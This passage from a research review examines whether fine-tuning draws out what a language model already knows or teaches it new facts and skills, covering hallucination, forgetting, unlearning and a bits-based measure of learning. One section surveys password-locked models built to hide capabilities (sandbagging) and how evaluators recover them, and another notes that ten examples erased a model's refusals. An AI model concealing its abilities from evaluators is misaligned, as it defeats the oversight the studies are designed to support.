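On average, a model learns facts it half knows about four times as fast as facts it has never produced. For these codes, however, a quickly learned fact was usually not one the model already knew, because latent facts were so rare. The model learned at most about 13 latent facts per epoch. Around the fourth epoch, it was learning about 70 facts per epoch that it had never produced, so a fact learned at that stage was most likely not latent.

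The speeds also come from a single training set-up. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, fine-tuned the same model on 200 of the ontology's terms, with the same LoRA settings, learning rate and number of epochs. The model learned 2.5% of the codes. Part of the reason may be that the training set was a quarter of the size, so the model received a quarter as many updates, roughly 625 compared with 2,500. Another part may be that the later study left out terms that curators never use. But the number of updates can't fully explain the result, since the model learned 77% of 200 codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do and where, under the same procedure. Pericharla and colleagues attribute that difference to how often the codes appear in the literature.

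How quickly a model learns a fact is therefore informative only in comparison with other facts in the same run, and no fixed number of epochs marks a fact as new. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi make a similar point about their own figures, which come from one model, one kind of fact and one set of training choices. They cite earlier work suggesting that up to 100 epochs might teach a model nearly all of the codes.

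"Known" and "unknown" are best treated as the ends of a scale. A model may state a fact always, sometimes, or once in 50 attempts, or it may only rank the fact highly when someone else proposes it. Any cutoff between known and unknown depends on how many attempts we choose to allow, and Li and Liu's definition had the same difficulty with competition problems.

### From facts to skills

An arbitrary fact, unlike a skill, can't be worked out from other examples. Knowing the code for ataxia doesn't help with the code for tremor, which is HP:0001337. But every long division uses the same procedure, so a pupil who has studied ten worked examples can do an eleventh.

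Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the same Llama model on 400 Gene Ontology codes and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong at the start. Over 20 epochs, the model got 22 of these right at some point, and it had occasionally produced almost all of those 22 before training. Learning some codes can't teach a model others, so elicitation is the natural explanation. Improvement on new long divisions would be harder to interpret, because the examples could have taught the method.

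Many facts are not fully arbitrary, and fine-tuning on them works more like fine-tuning on a skill. Gene symbols, for example, resemble the names they stand for, as TP53 does for "tumor protein p53". When Pericharla and colleagues trained on 200 such pairs, the model gained correct answers on 7–14% of the unseen ones, compared with under 1% for the arbitrary codes. It also lost correct answers on 5–6%, so the net gain was small. The model may have learned a naming pattern from the examples or recalled symbols from pretraining, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

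Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested a cleaner intermediate case. They took a relation that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label. If the label for Europe is "crab", Paris and Munich both map to "crab". They fine-tuned models on some of the places without revealing the rule, then tested them on the rest. For some kinds of relations, the models labeled the remaining places correctly.

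The labels were new to the model, since the researchers had assigned them at random, but it already knew how to group places by continent. So a model can generalise well from a small set of examples when part of what it has learned is entirely new, and neither "elicited" nor "taught" describes the whole result.

Across eleven models and 70 relations, the best predictor of later generalisation was how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the original answers from the model's activations before training, rather than whether the model could state the original facts. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. It remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for the model's recall of the original facts, the size of the relation and how often its subjects appear in pretraining text. Two sets of facts that a model recites equally well can therefore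 differ in how much new learning they support.

Random strings are the extreme case, because they share nothing with each other or with pretraining. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained LoRA weights to memorise such strings on top of a small frozen model. The LoRA weights could store slightly more when the frozen model had random weights than when it was pretrained, provided that training could also adjust the scale of the model's outputs. The study measured capacity, not speed, but it suggests that pretraining helps fine-tuning only when the new material is related to something the model learned in pretraining.

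Skills are also harder to trace back to pretraining. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined which pretraining documents most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the answer itself appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, it almost never did. Different problems of the same mathematical type tended to share influential documents, as if the models had drawn on examples of the method. Searching a corpus for a method is therefore harder than searching for a code, because the method may be spread over many texts that never mention the task.

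The ordering found with facts probably carries over to skills. A model should need less training to become reliable at something it can occasionally do before fine-tuning than at something it never does. The Berkeley group's results from repeated sampling fit this pattern.

The speeds at which models learn facts do not carry over to skills. Each arbitrary fact has to be learned from its own examples, while a thousand demonstrations of one skill all push the weights in a similar direction. A simple skill that a model lacks might therefore take fewer passes through the data than a single unfamiliar code. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi acknowledge that skills also have no obvious moment of success. A model can carry out five steps of a proof and fail at the sixth, whereas its answer for a code is either right or wrong.

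## Why learning new facts makes a model hallucinate

Fine-tuning a PaLM 2 model on unknown facts made it give wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. Models also make things up about subjects they never knew, such as the life of an obscure person. Researchers call both hallucination, but the causes are probably different. A learned habit of guessing explains wrong answers about unfamiliar things, while the damage to familiar facts seems to come mainly from new facts interfering with them. If only new knowledge causes this damage, then finding it would show that fine-tuning had taught the model something.

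### Learning to guess

When a fine-tuning example asks for something the model doesn't know, the model can lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such questions, without learning the answer itself. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this "blind guess" becomes the model's default for any unfamiliar question. The guess is the distribution of answers, *P*, that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar training examples when the same distribution is used for every question.

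They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one training set, the target letters were evenly spread. In another, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread across all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

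Kang and colleagues trained a model on short factual questions, changing the target answer to "I don't know" for unfamiliar examples. The model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar, whereas a model trained on the true answers made things up. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned regardless of familiarity, and it didn't learn when to use the reply.

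Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also earned −3, but declined to answer them when doing so earned 0.

This is strong evidence about what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it. But it doesn't explain the PaLM 2 model's new errors, which were on questions it had been able to answer. It may be that a model trained to guess starts guessing even when it knows the answer. If so, training on any unknown facts should do about the same damage.

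### New facts among the old

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They could therefore calculate the loss of an ideal model that predicts each attribute only from how common its values are. A model with a higher loss than this on people who weren't in its training data is confidently wrong about them. Their model reached that state almost as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, so this kind of hallucination doesn't require fine-tuning. The model was still less confident about these people than about those in its training data.

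Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replay, which mixes old biographies into the training data, helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial collapse.

Training on the new people barely changed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on other tokens, although the researchers had suspected it would disrupt them. A toy network with no attention layers showed the same collapse, so they attribute it to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts.

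Kaplan and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of the new facts matters. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts fell by 15 points, but that drop did not occur when they left the unknown facts out of training. They then taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, learning the countries of the name-like places lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, compared with about 4 points for the random identifiers.

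Both sets contained the same number of unknown facts, so neither a general habit of guessing nor a shortage of storage space would explain this difference. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for random identifiers and 10.3 for fully name-like ones, with two kinds of mixed name in between at 3.8 and 7.2. Replacing the countries with invented ones made almost no difference.

To explain this, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as a matrix that links a vector for each subject, called its key, to an answer. A training step on a new fact changes the score of a candidate answer for an old subject by

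Δ*s* = *η* · *A* · (*k*_new · *k*_old)

where *η* is the learning rate, *A* depends only on the answers, and the last term measures how much the two keys overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. The pushes from many new facts partly cancel, but their spread grows with the number of facts multiplied by the average squared overlap.

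The account fits the ranking of the four kinds of name, but has trouble when the number of names also varies. Before fine-tuning, the average similarity to real cities in the model's last layer was 0.45 for random identifiers and 0.71 for name-like places. If those figures measure the relevant overlap, a million identifiers should do more damage than 10,000 name-like places, yet they did less. Kaplan and colleagues claim only to predict orderings, but this comparison is also an ordering, so the mismatch suggests that either last-layer similarity is a poor measure of overlap or the account is incomplete.

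They describe the overlap that matters as one of meaning, but this is also unclear, because their name-like places share pieces of text with real names. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated wording from meaning in the tasks themselves. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

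Dang and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the model paying less attention to the name in the question. This seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, but the two studies used very different models and training. Kaplan and colleagues also found that training only the feed-forward layers did as much harm as training the whole model. That is compatible with a shift in attention, because attention also depends on what the other layers pass to it. One of Dang and colleagues' own experiments is a stronger objection. When they penalised changes to the output of the attention layers, the model made fewer errors on real-world questions, even though its attention to the names fell further. Reduced attention may therefore be more a symptom than a cause.

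### Lost facts or lost access

A model that stops answering a question correctly may still store the fact. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage. The researchers took copies of the model from various points in the stage, briefly retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% for the copy taken at 150 steps and to 96% for the one taken at the end. The retraining didn't include the tested answers, so the model must have kept them.

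Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, which Zucchet also co-authored, recovered old facts without using any old data. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people whose answers differed from those of the old facts they tracked. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

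Their explanation is that learning the new facts at first shifts the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model now scores the new answers above the correct old ones. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with training, which reverses it. The lasting loss comes from small changes to each old fact's representation, which continue to build up.

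When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, the model's recall of old facts did not recover by itself. But for both kinds of data, removing only the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edited model also lost some of the new facts, but it recalled more old facts than the unedited model did at the same accuracy on new facts.

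Dang and colleagues' remedy also suggests that the model loses access to known facts rather than having them erased. They trained a model on facts it didn't know, then switched to facts it knew for the last 20% of the data. Its accuracy on other known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The last portion helped even with kinds of fact it didn't cover, and it could hardly have restored those answers if they had been erased.

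These results complicate the claim that new facts overwrite old ones, but they are compatible with interference, which can hide a fact as well as erase it. Guessing is compatible with both, since a model may guess about unfamiliar people while also losing access to what it knows. It is harder to say how much of the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments is permanent. In their data, new and old facts often shared the same answers, and when Palit and colleagues drew new answers from the same pool as all the old ones, they saw only a slow, steady decline. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of their models' errors may reflect poor recall. Retraining those models on some of the old facts and testing them on the rest, as Zheng and colleagues did with theirs, would help to distinguish poor recall from permanent loss.

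### Keeping the old facts while learning new ones

The simplest way to avoid the damage is to match the fine-tuning data to what the model already knows, an approach that *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies. But this doesn't teach the model new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried to teach new facts without the damage, using a method called self-distillation.

They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy. They then train on known and unknown facts together, with a second term in the loss:

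*L* = *L*_task + *λ* · *L*_distill

The second term grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the frozen copy's, and *λ* sets the term's weight. The frozen copy hasn't learned the new facts, so this penalty somewhat hinders learning them. With *λ* = 1, however, the model learned nearly as many as with standard fine-tuning.

| Training method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
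|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 95.8% | none in training |
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation left the model about 2 points below its peak of 93%, compared with 15 points for standard fine-tuning. Penalising changes to the weights was much less effective. The benefit apparently comes from preserving the probabilities of plausible answers. Applying the self-distillation penalty only to the frozen copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to all of them, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

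The method also worked on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The evidence from ordinary instruction data is weaker. After training on 15,000 general examples, factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. But the test had only 229 questions, and standard fine-tuning left accuracy 2.6 points, or about six questions, below where it started.

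A different method gives a similar result. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one feed-forward layer with a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used unusually heavily for a new fact. For the same amount of new knowledge, scores on Natural Questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method. The sparse method also used a different architecture and optimiser, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the method on a small Qwen model and also found little forgetting. However, the method improved a medical exam score by only 2.5 points, less than LoRA or full fine-tuning did.

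### Harm as a sign of teaching

With ordinary training, the more new facts a model learns, the worse it does on old ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24% of the unknown facts and ended at 88.3% accuracy on held-out known ones, between the results for attention-only training and standard fine-tuning. Strengthening half-known facts seems safer than teaching new ones. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people it had rarely seen in its initial training, and its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70% without the rapid collapse that training on new people caused.

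But a model can also learn new facts with little damage. A model trained with self-distillation learned 93.4% of the unknown facts with a loss of about 2 points, and a researcher who looked only for damage could easily have concluded that it had learned nothing new. The same mistake is possible with standard fine-tuning if the new facts resemble nothing the model knows, as with the million random identifiers. So the absence of damage is poor evidence that fine-tuning only elicited what the model had already learned.

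Fine-tuning can also harm a model without teaching it new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model only on facts it knew very well, its accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 15% to 5%. Training that included unknown facts left it at about 14%. Practice on well-known facts had apparently made weakly known ones harder to recall. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. Because the damage was so easy to reverse, its size is a poor measure of how much the first ten examples had taught the model.

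Damage to well-known facts is therefore useful evidence only when comparing two runs that use the same training method and differ only in whether they include the doubtful material. A larger drop in accuracy on those facts in the run that includes it would suggest that the model had absorbed something new. This comparison has worked only for facts. A new way of reasoning may not compete with stored facts, and may help the model use them. Training on LIMO's mathematics solutions also raised the model's score on graduate science questions, which could happen whether the training elicited a skill or taught one.

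## Models whose skills were hidden on purpose

Researchers can judge indirectly whether fine-tuning taught a model something by counting examples, sampling the model repeatedly or looking for damage to its other knowledge. To check these methods, they need a model whose skills they already know. Several groups have therefore taken models that could do a task and trained them to hide the skill. Fine-tuning usually brings the skill back with very little data, sometimes a single example. But some kinds of tasks need several hundred examples, and in at least one case the skill barely came back.

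### A secret phrase as the answer key

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A model's score with the password measures what it can do, while an evaluator who doesn't know the password would see only the lower score. The researchers then fine-tuned each locked model without using the password and measured how far its score rose.

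This design avoids the circularity in the Codex paper's definition of a capability, which relied on fine-tuning to reveal latent skills. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform the task, and they count a prompt as reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. The password contains no algebra or programming, so a model that solves problems only when the prompt includes the password must already have the skill. Researchers can establish this without fine-tuning, so they can use it as an independent check on what fine-tuning does.

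The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU.

### One demonstration or several hundred

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance if the model trained on it many times. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations.

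The researchers hid all four skills in much the same way, so the difference probably comes more from the demonstrations than from how well each skill was hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. A choice among four letters conveys at most two bits, and a model can memorise a few letters without changing how it answers other questions.

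The number of examples needed to recover a skill doesn't reliably show whether fine-tuning elicited the skill or taught it. A cutoff of 100 examples would correctly classify the recovery of programming as elicitation, but it would wrongly classify the recovery of MMLU performance as teaching, since the model had both skills all along.

Transfer between subjects is more informative. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, and performance in the other areas recovered as much as if the demonstrations had covered all of them. When they locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also helped restore the other. Programming examples can't teach much competition mathematics, so the training must mostly have elicited a skill the model already had. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent.

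As a check, they fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model that those models already imitated. These answers should have added nothing, yet scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. As with random rewards in reinforcement learning, the training itself may have disturbed whatever was suppressing the skill. The effect was small and was strongest with four times as many passes through the data as in the main experiments, so it explains little of the main result.

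### Where the demonstrations fell short

Fine-tuning on reference critiques written by GPT-4 never raised the code-critique models to the score they reached with the password. The reference critiques caused this shortfall, but an evaluator without the password might have concluded that the models had reached their limit. The models had learned to write stronger critiques through earlier reinforcement learning, which produced better results than imitating the references could. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on samples of those stronger critiques instead, the models came very close to their full score.

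Weak demonstrations had a similar effect. Models trained on answers from Llama-7B, an older and less capable model, outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below their own level with the password, however many examples they saw. Wrong answers did little harm in the reasoning experiments, but a strong reasoning model had written the solutions in the best-known of those, which may explain the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their result suggests such a test could underestimate the newer model.

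Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and critiques. It did much worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model with only 1 billion parameters, which seldom produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward.

That failure shows a weakness of judging a model by repeated sampling. If Li and Liu's budget covered only a modest number of samples, much of the mathematical skill would fall outside the model's accessible support. Restoring the skill with one demonstration would then count as creating a capability, even though the model already had it. Their definition also allows some training, so a large enough budget would avoid this mistake.

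### Skills that are harder to recover

Hofstätter and colleagues designed a new kind of locked model to resist elicitation better than the standard kind. On a code-generation task, fine-tuning was the only method they tested that recovered the hidden skill, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

Later results on multiple-choice questions are more mixed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores each method closes:

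recovery = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

In eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with ordinary password locks, fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap between performance without the password and performance with it. A figure above 100% means the model did better after training than it had with the password. The researchers then built their own version of the harder kind of locked model. With the password, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the original model's, so the skill was intact, but fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap.

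In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested four Mistral models from the Hofstätter study. Fine-tuning on a small set of correct answers gave average accuracies of 18–39% on the models with ordinary locks and 29–58% on those with supposedly harder locks. Results varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning of one ordinary-lock model averaged 28% over five runs, with a spread of 17 points either way. A more selective method, which trained a few parameters attached to particular attention heads, reached about 52% on both ordinary-lock models, so standard fine-tuning had left much of the skill hidden.

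These studies used different models and training settings, so it is hard to say why they disagree. The type of answer may be part of the reason. The favourable result for the harder models came from writing code, and Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that multiple-choice skills need more examples. Whatever the reason, Le and colleagues' harder model is a counterexample to the rule that a skill comes back quickly if it is present.

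### A thin wrapper over an old skill

Most hidden skills do come back quickly. To explain why, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning often leaves an old skill intact. It changes the model's behaviour by adding a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, while most of the underlying computation stays the same.

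In one experiment, researchers trained models with about 3 million parameters to count letters in strings. In the version that shows the wrapper most clearly, the letter to count was almost always "a". The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count "b", using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could get every answer right by counting each "a" as before and adding one. Afterward, it did badly when asked to count "a".

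The researchers used pruning to find out whether the old skill had survived. They searched for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task, and deleted them. Deleting only 5 to 15 neurons made the model much better at the old task, counting "a", and worse at the new one. Deleting neurons is very unlikely to build a counting procedure from nothing, so the old procedure must have still been there, and the deleted neurons had been changing its result.

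Jain and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier like those in the studies of stored facts, on the output of each layer. After fine-tuning, the probe could usually still recover the number of times "a" appeared, and its accuracy rose through the layers much as it had before. A probe can't show that the model uses this information, but pruning changed the model's answers, and together the two results make a good case that the skill survived.

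The wrappers were clearest when the learning rate in fine-tuning was a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining. At a tenth of the pretraining average, the probe became less accurate in the models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore commonly produces a wrapper, but larger updates can alter the skill underneath.

### How much faster an old skill returns

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task, a method they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had often counted "b" in pretraining recovered the ability to count "a" within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely counted "b" took about 3,000. For comparison, the researchers taught counting "a" to a model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining. It needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

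Even in this controlled setting, reviving an old skill could take two thirds as long as teaching a new one. Without a comparison model, an observer would have had no good way to tell whether the 3,000-step run had revived a skill or taught one.

They found a similar pattern in language models trained on simple children's stories. These models had learned to write plot twists, and the researchers used several methods to train them not to. The table shows results for the most effective method, at two learning rates, and for a control model pretrained only on stories without twists. All three models were then trained to write twists. The figures are the share of stories that contained a twist, according to a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier.

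| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists improved faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The percentages are also rough, because nearly all of those in the paper are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as sixteen stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. For the models that had learned twists before, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

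### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Retraining a model on a skill could revive the skill or teach it again. For facts, researchers can tell which happened by retraining on some facts and testing on the rest, as Zheng and colleagues did. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this test to unlearning, training intended to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another and retrained the model on four fifths of them.

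They divided the unlearned model's accuracy on facts left out of the retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities, which means that unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

A control experiment supports this reading. The researchers took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, trained it on most of them and tested it on the rest. It never got more than 31.2% right on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would average 25%, so the retraining was not teaching the missing answers.

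The test is less conclusive when the facts don't come back. Deeb and Roger also taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied the same unlearning methods. With two of the three methods, the ratio was below 35%, little more than guessing might produce. Those methods may have removed the birthdays, perhaps because fine-tuning had stored them only superficially, as the researchers suspect. But they acknowledge that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

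This test is also difficult to use on skills such as coding, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because examples of a skill, unlike arbitrary facts, are not independent of each other.

### How well hidden skills represent latent ones

The models in most of these experiments learned a skill and later learned to hide it. Greenblatt and colleagues worried that this might make the skill unusually easy to recover, so they built a toy task in which they could train small models from scratch. Each problem gave a list of four numbers and some functions, chosen from a set of 32, to apply to it. Without the password, the models were supposed to act as if half of the 32 functions did nothing. One group learned all the functions before learning to hide them, while another learned the hidden behaviour from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to recover to the same level.

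That is still a small amount of data, but even the second group had practised giving correct answers whenever the password appeared. A base model that has seen long, self-correcting solutions in its pretraining data but seldom writes them has had much less direct practice. In the main experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the models to do well on the tasks. They warn that strong behaviour may be less "salient" in realistic models, and so harder to bring out. The single demonstration that restored a locked programming skill is therefore a poor guide to how many demonstrations a naturally latent skill would need.

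In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which concealed skills, and another team tried to identify those two (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the affected task fully restored the hidden performance in every case the researchers tried. But it also raised the score of one of the models without concealed skills by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. The researchers kept whichever version from the training run scored best on the test, which would tend to exaggerate gains for every model.

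The size of a gain could also be misleading. One model's skill at computer security challenges was locked behind a password. Entering the password raised its score by 13 points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. At least some of the gain from training therefore came from something other than removing the lock, whether ordinary elicitation or new learning.

Tic-tac-toe shows most clearly why rapid improvement isn't enough to infer a hidden skill. After training on one winning game, most models won or drew nearly every time, including some that had no hidden skill. Their opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had just seen, without knowing how to play well.

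## Counting the bits a model absorbs in fine-tuning

Password-locked models often needed only one written program to recover a programming skill, but a few hundred answer letters to recover a multiple-choice skill. The difference is smaller when measured in bits instead of examples. At two bits each, 300 letters carry about 600 bits. A 600-token program carries the same amount if the model's loss on it averages one bit per token.

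The problem also affects comparisons between training methods. Tan and colleagues measured how much random text LoRA can memorise. They cite the argument that a right-or-wrong reward gives reinforcement learning at most about one bit per sampled answer, while a demonstration carries information in every token.

Donoway and colleagues measure learning in bits. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates how much a model has learned from its training answers that also helps it predict new ones. This is a clear improvement on counting examples, and some evidence suggests that EDL is lower when a model already has a relevant skill. But EDL also depends on how researchers train the model and what they test it on, so it can't show on its own whether they elicited a skill or taught it.

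### How the measure works

A loss in bits is also the length of a message, so Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with a story about two people. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Both have the original model, the same training program and settings, and all the training inputs, but only Alice has the answers.

Alice could send Bob the new weights, but for a large model that might take billions of bits. Instead, she sends the answers one at a time. She encodes the first answer using the original model's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his identical copy. Both then train on that example and use their updated models, which are still identical, for the second answer. As the models improve, the messages get shorter. After the last answer, Bob can repeat Alice's remaining passes through the data without receiving anything more, and he ends up with her fine-tuned model.

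The total length of the messages is the sum of the losses on the first pass through the data. Each loss comes from just before the model trains on that answer, so memorising an answer can't make its own message shorter. However, not everything Alice sends improves Bob's model. Even a well-trained model can't predict the exact wording of every new answer, and each message includes some of this leftover uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues estimate it from the final model's average loss on new test examples, and subtract that figure once for each training example:

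EDL = (*ℓ*₁ − *L*_test) + (*ℓ*₂ − *L*_test) + … + (*ℓ*ₙ − *L*_test)

Here *ℓ*₁ is the loss on the first answer before the model trains on it, *ℓ*₂ is the loss on the second, and so on up to the *n*th. *L*_test is the final model's average test loss. On a graph of the first pass, EDL is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss. An older measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts the lowest loss any model of the same kind could reach, which researchers seldom know.

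Suppose a training set has 20 items, the first loss is 2.0 bits and the final test loss is 0.1. If the losses are 2.0, 0.5, 0.2 and then 0.1 for the other 17 items, they add up to 4.4 bits. Subtracting 20 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 2.4 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily by 0.1 per item, from 2.0 to 0.1, the total is 21 bits and the EDL is 19. By this measure, the model absorbs about eight times as much in the second case, even though the number of items and the first and final losses are the same.

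Donoway and colleagues' equation implies that EDL per item is a lower bound on how much training improves a model's predictions, although they describe it as an upper bound. The improvement in expected loss equals EDL per item plus the gap between the starting loss and the average loss during the first pass, and that gap is not negative if training works. In the example, the loss improves by 1.9 bits whether it falls suddenly or steadily, but EDL per item is 0.12 bits with the sudden fall and 0.95 with the steady one. A small EDL can therefore accompany a large improvement, which is what the researchers expect from elicitation.

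Later work gives some support to the idea that the excess bits end up in the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that prequential regret, which is closely related to EDL but not the same, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. Donoway and colleagues define regret by comparing the first-pass losses with a fixed model's losses on the same training answers, whereas EDL uses losses on new answers. The theorem also takes the inputs as given and measures description length relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

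### The expected pattern for elicitation and teaching

To distinguish the two kinds of learning, Donoway and colleagues track how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. They expect it to fall steadily in elicitation, because the earliest examples bring out most of the skill and later ones add little. In teaching, they expect it to rise at first, while the model is still putting together the pieces of a new skill. They also expect total EDL, relative to the model's improvement, to be small in elicitation and large in teaching.

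The table shows the patterns that the two 20-item examples produce. It assumes that a fresh copy of the model makes one pass through each training set, that its test loss afterwards equals the loss it would have had on the next item, and that the loss never falls below 0.1.

| Training items | EDL per item, sudden fall | EDL per item, steady fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
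| 5 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a toy model in which a task consists of *K* separate concepts. Each training example illustrates one of them at random, and one example is enough to learn a concept, which lowers the loss on later examples of it by Δ bits. The expected EDL per example is then

EDL/*n* = (*K*Δ/*n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)]

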